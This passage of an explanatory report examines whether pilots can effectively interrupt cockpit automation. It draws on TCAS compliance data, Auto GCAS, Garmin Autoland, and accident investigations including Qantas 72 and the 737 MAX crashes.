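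Resuming automatically conflicts with the rule that a stop should stay in force, and the better choice depends on what happens if the operator forgets. A truck driver who overrides automatic braking and forgets is safer if the braking comes back. But if a pilot stops the wrong checklist and then turns to the radio, it is safer for the checklist to stay stopped, because resuming automatically would finish it. The design should default to the state that does less harm when nobody is paying attention, and make that state visible.

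Herrmann also allows the system to end an intervention that could become dangerous. This would protect a driver who takes over and then falls asleep. It also means the operator no longer has the final say, so the system has to assess the danger more accurately than the operator does.

Some of what an operator needs is outside the machine. Herrmann thinks many employees will reject an automated result only if their organisation backs them. He also wants systems to record interventions, so that colleagues can discuss them and engineers can see patterns. If drivers suspend the brakes at every motorway entrance, for example, the manufacturer should change the braking system.

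Intervenability is still a proposal. Herrmann derived the six levels from a theory of how people plan actions, not from experiments, and says nobody has yet built a complete interface of this kind. He adds that laboratory studies are difficult because people intervene in exceptional situations, which are hard to predict or reproduce.

### A test for a stop function

Anyone who hears that a person "can always stop" a system can ask its designers the following questions.

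1. What is the first thing that would look wrong to the operator, and how many seconds later would the harm occur?
2. How long did the slowest operator take to stop the sequence in a test with other work to do, and how long did the machine then take to halt?
3. What does the system do if nobody responds?
4. Which steps can't anyone reverse, and what makes the system wait before each of them?
5. If the sequence stops after any given step, how long can the equipment safely stay in that condition?
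6. What could restart the sequence, and would the operator know?
7. How does the operator finish the job after stopping it?

If the answer to the second question is "we haven't measured it," the operator has permission to stop the system but may not be able to.

The Delft checklist does well on the fourth question but poorly on the first, because its progress bar looks the same whether the right or wrong switch is moving. The experiment does not answer the second question because it did not measure how quickly pilots could stop a sequence.

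## Where has interruptible automation worked in aircraft?

The clearest successes are in emergencies, when an aircraft has to manoeuvre within seconds or the pilot may be unable to fly. The autopilot on some airliners can steer clear of another aircraft, some US fighters can pull up automatically to avoid hitting the ground, and some smaller aircraft can land without the pilot's help. A conscious pilot can override any of these systems.

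### How pilots avoid a collision by hand

Airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which uses transponder signals from nearby aircraft and does not rely on ground equipment. If another aircraft comes too close, TCAS first alerts the pilots. If a collision becomes likely, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend, level off or keep to a certain vertical speed. When both aircraft need an advisory, the two units coordinate so that one aircraft passes above the other.

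To follow an advisory by hand, the pilot disconnects the autopilot and adjusts the aircraft's pitch until its vertical speed is in the green zone on an indicator. A climb advisory normally requires 1,500 feet per minute, and international standards assume that the pilot starts to respond within five seconds. According to FlightGlobal, the job is delicate, the instrument is relatively unfamiliar, and pilots often overreact.

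Pilots also get little practice outside the simulator. *What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020) found one advisory for every 6,567 flight hours in European radar data. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would get one about every eight years.

The collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, is the best-known example of a wrong response. In July 2002, an air traffic controller noticed late that a Russian airliner and a cargo jet were converging, and told the airliner's crew to descend. TCAS then instructed the airliner to climb and the cargo jet to descend. The cargo crew followed TCAS, but the airliner's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. They collided, and all 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

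Airbus' *Preventing mid-air collisions with smart automation* (2023) attributes the inconsistent reactions to the lack of a clear, shared procedure. The International Civil Aviation Organization and national authorities decided that TCAS advisories would take precedence over a controller's instructions. Airbus also developed a function that lets the autopilot fly these advisories.

### What changes when the autopilot flies the manoeuvre

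If the autopilot is on when TCAS issues an advisory, it stays on and flies the manoeuvre. If the pilot is flying by hand, the pilot follows the flight director, a familiar set of guidance cues on the main display. The pilot's earlier choice to use the autopilot or fly by hand therefore determines whether the response is automatic.

In *Not all or nothing, not all the same*, Save classifies this as a change in execution from D2 (step-by-step support) to D6. The decision level stays at C4, because TCAS already chose and announced the manoeuvre when pilots flew it by hand.

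Save disputes claims that this takes the pilot out of the loop or removes the risk of pilot error. The crew must still monitor the manoeuvre, be ready to talk to the controller and take the necessary actions once TCAS announces that the conflict is over. The pilots can also disconnect the autopilot and fly manually. These are their duties, but the experiments on supervision give reason to doubt that people always monitor as closely as they should.

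The function makes the aircraft follow TCAS even if the crew does nothing. It would have made the right response easier at Überlingen, but a crew determined to follow the controller could still have disconnected the autopilot and descended. The collision is therefore a good argument for automatic execution but not for the right to interrupt. The rule giving TCAS priority addresses the crew's choice more directly.

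Many aircraft still lack the function. According to *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*, Airbus has fitted it to every A350 and A380, to A330s built since April 2012 and to the A320 family since February 2017. In September 2021, about a third of A330s and 31% of the A320 family had it.

### How often pilots follow the advisory

Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, examined 12 months of radar data from busy European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) judged pilots' responses to collision-avoidance instructions in two ways.

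The stricter method checks only whether the aircraft has reached the required vertical speed. The other also accounts for how the aircraft was moving before the advisory. For example, if an aircraft is descending at 1,500 feet per minute when TCAS instructs it to climb, the pilot has five seconds to react, which leaves three of the first eight seconds to change the aircraft's vertical speed. In three seconds, the expected acceleration changes that speed by about 1,450 feet per minute, so the aircraft is still descending slightly. The stricter method counts this as flying in the opposite direction, while the other counts it as following the advisory.

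| Test of compliance | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: the aircraft has reached the required vertical speed | 37.9% | 55.1% |
| Adjusted: the aircraft has reached the speed it could achieve by then | 55.0% | 53.7% |
| Adjusted, plus weak responses in the right direction | 86.4% | 82.1% |

Most pilots evidently start to do the right thing, but many respond too slowly or too gently. They complied less often when TCAS instructed them to climb or descend. Compliance with these advisories never exceeded 33% by either method, although about another 40% responded weakly under the adjusted method. About 5% moved the wrong way.

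Radar data is an imperfect measure of whether pilots complied, because the position of the turning antenna can delay a message by up to three seconds and software estimates the vertical speed. It also doesn't show why a pilot didn't comply. Two-thirds of the advisories only required the aircraft to level off, often when it was about to do so anyway, so a poor response to one of those may do no harm. Michalski and Drozdowski found that aircraft whose pilots complied passed each other with more vertical distance, but they had too few cases of seriously reduced separation to estimate the added risk of not complying.

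Pilots report a better record than the radar data suggests. *TCAS RA Not Followed*, by EUROCONTROL and IATA (the airlines' trade association), reports a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries. The pilots said they did not follow 15% of advisories and flew in the opposite direction on 6%. Pilots may not remember, or even know, that they climbed at 900 feet per minute when they should have climbed at 1,500.

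### Whether the autopilot does better

Trials suggest that linking the autopilot to the airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS, the general name for systems such as TCAS) works. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Link autopilot with ACAS (Airborne Collision Avoidance System)* (2011) reports that the automatic response cut the delay to no more than four seconds in a 2011 exercise in Toulouse. That is only a second better than the standard for pilots, so most of the gain probably comes from meeting the standard every time. A later SESAR Joint Undertaking note likewise forecasts more consistent responses if every aircraft gets the function.

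In an American experiment reported in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013), pilots complied fully in 68% of runs, although on average they complied for 96.6% of the time an advisory lasted. Automatic execution increased full compliance but greatly reduced compliance during crossing climbs, in which the aircraft climbs through the other aircraft's altitude. This is possibly because a crossing climb looks like flying towards the danger, so pilots are more tempted to intervene. A training programme also improved compliance.

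Evidence from ordinary flights is scarce. Michalski and Drozdowski found little difference between aircraft types, and the A320 family did not stand out. If a third of the A320 family followed every advisory automatically and pilots of the rest followed half of theirs, the family as a whole would follow about 67%. The result is a reason not to assume a very large improvement in service, but it doesn't rule one out, because the study did not separate aircraft with the automatic function from those without, and the function was less common when Eurocontrol collected the data.

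### Pulling up before the ground

The US Air Force has better evidence that its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) works. The system prevents controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground. This can happen when a pilot loses consciousness in a tight turn, becomes disoriented or concentrates too hard on a target. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such accidents account for 26% of the Air Force's aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

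Auto GCAS continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a collision, it waits until the last moment when the aircraft can still recover, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, five times the force of gravity. The pilot doesn't have to do anything, but can override the manoeuvre.

The system is triggered by the time left before impact, which works better than a fixed altitude because the height an aircraft needs to pull up depends on its speed and angle. Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year* describes two F-16 pilots who lost consciousness in 2020. The system pulled one aircraft up at about 2,600 feet above the ground and the other at about 4,000. A fixed trigger at 2,600 feet would have been too late for the second pilot. A trigger at 4,000 feet would have saved both, but it would also have fired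 often, because fighter pilots fly low on purpose.

Waiting until the last moment reduces these nuisance activations, which gives pilots less reason to switch the system off. It also leaves them almost no time to consider a veto before the manoeuvre starts, so the override is more useful during the pull-up, for instance if the pilot can see that the terrain data is wrong. It is reasonable for the system to act first because an unnecessary pull-up usually does much less harm than a missed one.

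Before the system entered service, engineers recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 test flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. By the usual statistical rule for tests without failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 560 pull-ups. That rate would be very good for a system that acts only when the aircraft would otherwise crash, although it would be poor for one that flies the aircraft all day.

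Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014, the highest published count. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 F-16s. Both organisations have an interest in the system's success, but the Air Force Safety Center also credited it with saving the two pilots in 2020. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped with the recovery, but the Safety Center concluded that they would have been too late on their own.

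The system also saved at least one conscious pilot. Air Force Magazine describes an early case in which the system recovered an aircraft from a steep strafing attack a fraction of a second before impact. The pilot could have used the override, but presumably did not realise how close the ground was.

Pilots' trust matters because a pilot who distrusts the system may override a pull-up that would have saved the aircraft. Fighter Sweep interviewed current and former F-16 pilots and had yet to meet one who disliked the system. The interviews were informal, so other pilots may be less enthusiastic. They also don't show whether pilots would recognise a false activation or still trust the system after several.

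The Air Force began using Auto GCAS on the F-35 in 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will install it on two more types of aircraft. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, describes a version that also avoids other aircraft.

### Descending and landing without the pilot

Some aircraft can also make an emergency descent automatically when the crew doesn't respond. If cabin pressure fails at high altitude, the pilots may lose consciousness before they can bring the aircraft down. The automatic descent takes the aircraft to an altitude where people can breathe, which gives unconscious pilots a chance to recover. Pilots who are still alert can put on oxygen masks and take control.

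An automatic landing goes further because there may be no pilot to take over at the end. Garmin, a cockpit electronics maker, received approval in May 2020 for Autoland, the first certified system of this kind. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) explains that the system can start by itself or when anyone on board presses a button. Autoland then takes full control, chooses an airport, contacts air traffic control and lands. In LOAT's terms, a start by a passenger's button press resembles D4, while an automatic start resembles D6.

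When the only pilot of a small aircraft can't fly it, the alternative to automation is poor. Hackaday's *How Advanced Autopilots Make Airplanes Safer When Humans Go AWOL* (2026) notes that passengers in small aircraft have taken over from the pilot a few times, with variable results. Some pilots have no passenger who could take over.

Autoland is designed to land an aircraft when the pilot is incapacitated, but both pilots were conscious during its first emergency use. On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet. FLYING Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* reports that Autoland activated automatically. It landed the aircraft safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. Garmin confirmed the activation and successful landing in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation*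 (2025).

The Federal Aviation Administration initially said that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control and that the emergency system had activated, ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) reported. Autoland also broadcast automated messages that the pilot was incapacitated. The aircraft's operator, Buffalo River Aviation, later corrected this. The pilots deliberately left the system in control as a conservative judgement, according to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*. The operator also said that they had put on oxygen masks at once and were ready to fly manually if the system malfunctioned, SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'* reports.

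This is close to the ideal use of D6. The system started by itself, and the two pilots, who could have stopped it, watched and decided not to. The account comes from the pilots' employer, which has reason to present their decision as careful, but it fits the successful landing and Garmin's statement.

The flight also exposed a weakness in the trigger. The pressure failure was real, but the announcement that the pilot was incapacitated was false and misled controllers about who could still fly. An unnecessary diversion is a minor harm if the pilots might have passed out minutes later. It would be a more serious one if the system sent the aircraft to an airport that a conscious crew had good reason to avoid.

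One successful landing is weak evidence of reliability, since a system that failed half the time would have an even chance of succeeding on its first emergency landing. By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland, but Daleo reports no other recorded emergency activation. For now, the case for its reliability depends more on testing and certification than on emergency use.

### What the successful systems have in common

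| | Airbus collision avoidance | Auto GCAS | Garmin Autoland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Climb, descend or adjust vertical speed | Roll level and pull up | Choose an airport, fly there and land |
| Trigger | A resolution advisory with the autopilot on | The last moment to avoid the ground | Signs that the pilot may be unable to fly, or a button press |
| Length | Seconds | Seconds | As long as it takes to reach a runway |
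| How the pilot takes over | Disconnects the autopilot | Uses the override | Disengages the system |

The two avoidance systems have a narrow task. Their designers know what a successful result looks like, and the aircraft has the data it needs to work towards it. A hydraulic checklist is less suited to automation because a sensor fault or a second failure can change the right action.

A clear trigger helps both the machine and the pilot. A TCAS advisory has a fixed meaning, so a pilot who hears "climb" knows what the autopilot should do next. The trigger for Auto GCAS is equally definite, and the system works even if the pilot is unconscious. Autoland has the hardest task of the three because it has to infer the pilot's condition from signs such as cabin pressure and whether the pilot is operating the aircraft.

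Pilots learn to intervene when a system produces false or unwanted activations. TCAS can issue an unwanted advisory when an aircraft is climbing quickly towards its assigned altitude, even if it is about to level off safely 1,000 feet below another. Botargues, in *The Airbus TCAS Alert Prevention (TCAP)*, calls these advisories operationally "undesired". Airbus developed a second function to prevent them, and SESAR tested the same approach, in which the aircraft automatically slows its climb or descent near the chosen altitude if there is traffic nearby. Preventing unwanted advisories is better than asking pilots to judge which ones to ignore.

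A short sequence limits how long the pilot must pay attention and how far the situation can change. Autoland lacks this advantage, but a long flight to the runway gives conscious pilots time to check the chosen airport and take over.

Finally, pilots already know how to disconnect an autopilot. They do it on ordinary flights, so they should find the control more easily under stress than one they have seen only in training. They also need to be able to fly the aircraft once the autopilot is off. Walsh (2026), in *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*, reports that a US safety committee for private and other non-airline flying warned that overreliance on autopilots and declining hand-flying skills can contribute to fatal crashes into terrain.

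These conditions are plausible, but we can't tell from three successful systems which of them are necessary. Autoland works even though its task isn't narrow and its sequence isn't short, perhaps because the main alternative is an aircraft that nobody is able to fly.

### How much of the benefit comes from the right to interrupt

Most of the measured benefit comes from automatic execution. The two F-16 pilots in Nevada couldn't use an override while they were unconscious. The pilot in the strafing attack was awake, but the system saved him by acting without waiting for him.

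The right to interrupt can reduce the benefit of automation. In the survey by EUROCONTROL and IATA, pilots' main reason for not following an advisory was that they could see the other aircraft. They gave this reason in 45% of those cases, or about 7% of all advisories. If those pilots also disconnected an autopilot flying the manoeuvre, automation could correct only the other 8% of advisories that pilots did not follow. Some of these pilots may have been right to rely on what they saw, but a pilot can misjudge the other aircraft's path or look at the wrong aircraft.

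Pilots can also disable protection by accident. Over 14 days, Michalski and Drozdowski found 696 airline flights, or 0.6% of the total, that spent at least five minutes above about 10,000 feet with TCAS set to give traffic warnings but no resolution advisories. In this mode, even an autopilot that can fly resolution advisories has none to follow. They believe most of these crews had selected the wrong mode, although some cases were probably technical faults.

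The right to interrupt is most valuable when the automation is wrong. IATA guidance requires pilots to follow an advisory immediately unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. When the autopilot is flying, pilots can use that exception only if they can disconnect it. The override may also make pilots more willing to accept automation. The King Air crew might have been less comfortable letting Autoland continue if they could not have taken back control.

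Measuring this would require counting how often pilots disconnect during an automatic manoeuvre, and how often they are right to do so. Airlines have flight recordings that could help. They regularly use such data to check how crews respond to advisories, but Drozdowski and Michalski note that airlines typically do not share the results.

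## Where have pilots failed to stop automatic actions?

Unlike most airlines, accident investigators publish second-by-second accounts of what pilots did, but mostly for flights on which something went wrong. In four well-documented cases between 1991 and 2019, pilots stopped an unwanted automatic action too late, too briefly or not at all.

### Engine power that nobody asked for

On 27 December 1991, a Scandinavian Airlines MD-81 took off from Stockholm with 129 people on board. Clear ice had formed on its wings because very cold fuel from the previous evening's flight had chilled the upper surfaces, and moisture had frozen on them. As the aircraft lifted off, ice broke away and went into both engines, which are mounted behind the wings.

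The damage was limited at first, but it made the right engine surge, meaning the airflow through it repeatedly broke down, with bangs and jerks. Reducing power can stop a surge. The captain pulled the right throttle back slightly, but an automatic function was already moving the throttles forward.

FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-81* explains the function, called Automatic Thrust Restoration (ATR). Many airlines reduced power soon after take-off to make less noise. If an engine then failed, the other might not produce enough thrust to keep the aircraft climbing, so ATR restored the power. It acted when the two engines differed by a set amount in both pressure ratio and fan speed. The throttle design meant that it moved both levers, including the one for the failed engine. The designers had assumed this would do no harm and had not foreseen trouble in both engines at once.

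In *Air Traffic Accident on 27 December 1991 at Gottrora, AB county* (1993), Sweden's accident investigation board (SHK) reconstructed the sequence from the flight recorders.

| Seconds after the captain began to raise the nose | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 | The right engine starts to surge |
| 35 | The throttle levers start to move forward |
| 43 | The captain reduces power slightly on the right engine |
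| 64 | The left engine starts to surge, which the pilots don't notice |
| 76 | The right engine fails |
| 78 | The left engine fails, about 3,200 feet up |

The captain glided the aircraft out of the cloud and into a field, where it broke into three pieces. Everyone survived.

The pilots could have stopped ATR by disengaging the automatic throttle. They had 29 seconds between the first movement of the levers and the first surge in the left engine. SHK concluded that the left engine would probably not have surged if its power had stayed where it was, and that the right one would probably have recovered if its power had been reduced enough.

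The pilots had 29 seconds to press a button, but they did not know there was anything to stop. SHK found that ATR was unknown within the airline, although it had been standard equipment on the type for years. The flight manual did not mention it by name until 1992. The instrument panel indicated the change of mode so discreetly that the pilots missed it. They were also flying in cloud, with vibrations that made the engine instruments hard to read. By the time the captain reduced power, ATR had raised the thrust of both engines about 7% above the take-off setting, according to *MD81, vicinity Stockholm Arlanda Sweden, 1991*.

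The pilots might not have stopped the surge even if they had known about ATR. The airline had not trained them to identify and correct a surge, and the captain reduced thrust too little to stop it. SHK treated both gaps in knowledge as contributory causes but blamed the accident mainly on the airline's inadequate procedures for removing ice.

In 1992, the FAA ordered a new procedure for engine surges, in which pilots disengage the automatic throttle, reduce power on the affected engine, and shut it down if the surging continues. This disables ATR before it can do harm, but only if the pilots recognise the surge. The Stockholm crew recognised the surge in the right engine but never the one in the left.

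### A command that lasted less than two seconds

The pilots of Qantas flight 72 had hardly any time to react. On 7 October 2008, their Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began sending intermittent false values, including for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. A wing stalls if this angle is too steep, so the flight computers lower the nose when it seems dangerously high.

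The computers had a filter for bad data that compared the three units. If one of the two units they normally used suddenly disagreed with the others, the computers used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. But the filter could not handle two false spikes 1.2 seconds apart. Two minutes after the trouble began, such a pair got through and the aircraft pitched down.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), says the command lasted less than two seconds. The forces threw almost all unbelted occupants to the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder pitch-down followed two minutes and 41 seconds after the first.

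The pilots pulled back on the sidestick promptly. According to *A333, en-route, West of Learmonth Australia, 2008*, this had no effect at first in either pitch-down, but the aircraft soon responded. The crew recovered from both descents within seconds, according to the ATSB's preliminary report. They therefore prevented a longer dive, but could not have prevented the first injuries. The pitch-down command lasted less than half the five seconds a pilot has to start responding to a TCAS advisory.

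The crew could have stopped the first pitch-down only by acting before it began. The faulty unit kept malfunctioning until somebody shut it down, and the crew had two minutes of warnings in which to do so. Most of those warnings were false, however. The unit flagged its data on the aircraft's position and movement as faulty, but sent the false angles of attack as valid. The pilots had no good reason to expect that the aircraft was about to pitch down.

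Airbus issued a procedure for crews, which became mandatory in Australia on 20 November 2008, according to the ATSB's *Safety issue*. Five weeks later, another A330 of the same airline had the same data fault but did not pitch down. The procedure may have helped, but it is hard to tell because the first aircraft had also had the fault in 2006 without pitching down.

Airbus also redesigned the filter, which is a better remedy because nobody has to react. The ATSB knew of no other pitch-down of this kind in more than 28 million flight hours, so few pilots would ever have used the procedure. Seat belts also reduced the harm. At least 60 seated passengers had theirs unfastened, and people not wearing one had more injuries and worse ones.

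### Fifty-five minutes to find the right switch

The crew of Lufthansa flight 1829 had plenty of time once they had stopped the aircraft's descent. Their Airbus A321 left Bilbao on 5 November 2014 with 109 people on board. The German investigation bureau's interim report, BFU (2015), describes how two of the aircraft's three angle-of-attack sensors froze in position during the climb, while the third still worked.

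An aircraft's angle of attack changes with speed and manoeuvre, but the two frozen sensors kept reading about 4.5 degrees. The computers step in to prevent a stall when the angle exceeds a limit, which falls as the aircraft flies faster. During the climb, the limit dropped to 4.2 degrees, below the frozen reading, so the computers responded as if the aircraft were close to a stall, although it was flying normally.

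The co-pilot noticed something odd on the speed display, disconnected the autopilot and pushed the nose down slightly. With the autopilot off, the protection took effect at once and lowered the nose further. Disconnecting the autopilot is the most familiar way to take control from the automation, but here the pilots then had to work against a different automatic function. The co-pilot pulled the sidestick up to three-quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at about 4,000 feet per minute. After some 45 seconds, he said that the aircraft was hardly responding. The captain took over, pulled fully back and levelled off at about 27,000 feet, some 4,000 feet below where the descent began.

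The captain had countered the automatic action but not ended it. He had to keep the sidestick more than halfway back to stay level. The pilots found no suitable procedure in their handbook. They reset two flight computers, which changed nothing, and then sent text messages to the airline's technicians.

The aircraft's fault message named the wrong sensor. The computers reject a sensor that differs too much from the average of all three. Two had frozen at nearly the same angle, so the one that differed was the one still working. The technicians suggested switching off the unit connected to that sensor if necessary, and the crew tried this without success.

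At 8:52, the technicians wrote that the other two sensors might be frozen. Five minutes later, they added that switching off one of the two units connected to them might be enough. The crew switched one off at 8:59, which also turned off the protection. The captain no longer had to pull, the autopilot worked again, and the aircraft landed safely 50 minutes later.

It had taken the crew 55 minutes to find the control. No switch was labelled as turning off the stall protection, so they had to remove the data it depended on. This also put the flight controls into a mode with fewer protections. (Designers disagree about whether pilots should be able to overrule such limits directly.)

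The crew eventually succeeded, partly because the captain could hold the aircraft level in the meantime. Airbus warned a month later that with two or three sensors blocked, the nose might keep dropping even if the pilot pulled fully back. It told pilots of the A320 family to switch off two of the three units, and issued similar instructions for the A330 and A340. European regulators made the procedure mandatory the next day. The BFU had found no damage to the sensors that explained why they stuck, and Airbus described the procedure as provisional.

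### Automatic trim that came back

The worst outcomes were the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, which killed 346 people. In both, pilots could stop the automatic action instantly, but it started again five seconds later.

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, and they tend to push the nose up further when the angle of attack is already high. Boeing countered this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. Pilots constantly adjust, or trim, the stabiliser so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column.

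*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes the original design of MCAS. The system worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted. It started if the reading from either of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors exceeded a threshold, so one faulty sensor could set it off.

Pilots had two ways to stop it:

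- The trim switches on the control wheels stopped or reversed the movement immediately. If the sensor still indicated a high angle, MCAS trimmed the nose down again after five seconds.
- Two cutout switches between the pilots disconnected the trim motor. This stop lasted until somebody moved the switches back, but it also disabled the electric trim on the control wheels, so the pilots had to trim by hand.

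#### Three flights with a false sensor reading

The first crew known to have faced a false activation did stop it. On a Lion Air flight with a faulty left sensor, the pilots countered several automatic inputs before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain moved the switches to cutout. When he moved them back, the problem returned almost at once, so he cut the motor out again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

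After landing, the captain told an engineer about warnings of disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes and a fault light. NTSB's summary of that conversation does not mention the automatic trim. The aircraft's next flight, on 29 October 2018, had a different crew but the same false reading. After the flaps were up, MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots trimmed it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS trimmed it down again. Extending the flaps stopped MCAS for almost two minutes. After the crew retracted them, it activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each input but did not fully reverse the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea.

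This shows the danger of a stop that doesn't last. Suppose the automation trims the nose down for ten seconds each time, and the pilot reverses only eight. After five rounds, the aircraft has ten seconds of uncorrected nose-down trim, even though the pilot responded every time. Pilots have to reverse almost all of the trim each time while also dealing with everything else.

On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines crew received a false angle-of-attack reading that was 59 degrees too high. MCAS moved the stabiliser for nine seconds. Three seconds later, the captain partly reversed this. He fully countered the next MCAS input, but the aircraft was still out of balance from the first. The pilots then discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data indicate that they used them.

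The switches had stopped MCAS, but the nose still tended to drop, and the crew had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The switches had also disconnected the electric trim motor, which would have been the easiest way to reverse what MCAS had done. About half a minute before the crash, the recorder registered two brief nose-up inputs from the electric trim. This indicates that the switches were no longer in cutout, presumably because the pilots wanted to use the motor again. Five seconds later, MCAS moved the nose down again.

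#### What Boeing assumed pilots would do

Boeing had considered an unwanted activation of MCAS and judged its consequences partly by how it expected pilots to respond. The table compares Boeing's assumptions with the recorded events.

| Boeing's assumption | What happened on the accident flights |
|---|---|
| Pilots readily recognise an unwanted movement and can counter it with the normal controls | Both crews countered it, but it kept returning |
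| Countering it takes no exceptional skill or strength | The Ethiopian crew had to keep pulling on the column even after they had apparently used the cutout switches |
| Pilots immediately trim away any heavy force on the controls | The Ethiopian captain's first response came about 12 seconds after the movement began and was only partial |
| Trained pilots follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser | Neither crew carried it out immediately |

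Boeing used these assumptions for flight controls on all its models, and they were consistent with the regulator's rules and guidance. They also fit the first Lion Air flight to some extent, since that crew did use the cutout switches after several rounds. The switches worked, but the assumptions were wrong about how soon pilots would use them and what condition the aircraft would be in by then.

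The assumptions also reduced what Boeing had to prove about the equipment. In aircraft certification, the severity of a possible failure determines how strictly the manufacturer has to guard against it. Because Boeing expected pilots to respond in time, it classed an unwanted activation as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The pilots' ability to interrupt became a reason to accept weaker safeguards in the machine. If pilots then respond later than expected, the aircraft is less protected both because of the delay and because the equipment had to meet a lower standard of reliability.

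#### Why the simulator tests looked better

Boeing had pilots respond to an unwanted stabiliser movement in an engineering simulator. Boeing triggered the movement directly, without simulating the broken sensor that would cause it in flight. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and noticed the nose drop, all of which pointed to the stabiliser.

On all three flights, the faulty sensor also made one control column shake continuously to warn of a stall, and made the two sides of the cockpit show different airspeeds and altitudes. These signs began around take-off, before MCAS first activated. Pilots are meant to lower the nose in response to a stall warning, but the crews' actual problem was that the automation was lowering it too far. There were separate checklists for disagreeing airspeeds and disagreeing altitudes, and the first Lion Air crew worked through both,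 as well as the checklist for a runaway stabiliser.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots' responses. It recommended that manufacturers consider every alert that a failure could trigger, and that the FAA require displays that help pilots find the most urgent action. It also called for validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said in a statement about the recommendations that the assumptions used to certify the aircraft did not match what these crews had experienced.

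The 2019 report relied on preliminary accounts from the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigations and did not analyse whether the pilots acted well, so it can't show how much a different crew or better training might have helped. But its criticism of the tests doesn't depend on that, because a test that leaves out the noise and competing warnings measures how quickly people can stop an action when they have little else to think about.

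Earlier research had already pointed to the weakness. The report quotes FAA research from 1996 that found secondary warnings could make it hard for crews to identify the main failure. It also cites a 2002 study by the FAA and industry that found no available method for estimating how likely pilots were to make errors with a particular design.

#### What changed after each crash

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the symptoms of a false angle-of-attack reading and told pilots to leave the switches in cutout for the rest of the flight. Four months later, the Ethiopian crew apparently moved the switches back out of cutout. The instruction was correct, but hard to follow for a crew who needed the electric trim.

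After the second crash, the FAA grounded the 737 MAX with an emergency order of prohibition, which is listed in its *737 MAX RTS Preliminary Summary v 1* (2021). Boeing redesigned MCAS to limit repeated activation, so a crew that reverses one automatic input can deal with the rest of the problem instead of repeating the correction every few seconds. This helps pilots more than another warning to use the cutout switches would, because they no longer have to make the stop permanent themselves.

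### What accident reports leave out

Accident files make pilots look worse at interrupting automation than they are, because investigators usually study flights that ended badly or came close. If a pilot notices an unwanted action, disconnects the automation and lands on time, there may be nothing to investigate.

How often 737 MAX crews appear to have stopped MCAS depends on which flights are counted. In the two accidents, neither crew stopped it for good. If the earlier Lion Air flight is included, one crew in three did. That flight is known in such detail because the same aircraft crashed on its next flight. Other crews may have dealt with false activations that attracted no attention, and nobody can work out a success rate without knowing how many did.

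The most relevant broader evidence comes from the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group's *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), a US review of autopilots, flight computers and the other systems that control an aircraft's path. It combined accident and major incident reports with two sources closer to everyday flying: a database of incidents reported by pilots and others in aviation, and records from observers who ride in the cockpit on ordinary flights and note errors and how crews handle them.

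The review made 29 findings and 18 recommendations. Overall, it is less alarming than the four cases. It credits these systems with contributing significantly to the lowest accident rate in commercial aviation's history, and its account of experience on the line begins with how pilots reduce risk. But it also tracks problems, including pilots who choose the wrong mode, don't understand the automation well enough or are out of the control loop. These problems resemble the laboratory findings on monitoring, and the evidence for them has the advantage of coming from working pilots.

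Each source has gaps. People can report only what they noticed, so the database would probably miss a crew who never realised that an automatic function had acted. The working group also searched for incident reports by keyword, which can miss those that describe the same problem in other words. Cockpit observers avoid these difficulties, but pilots may behave more carefully when someone is watching. Observers are also very unlikely to witness a failure as rare as the one on Qantas 72. Accident reports may be almost the only evidence of such failures.

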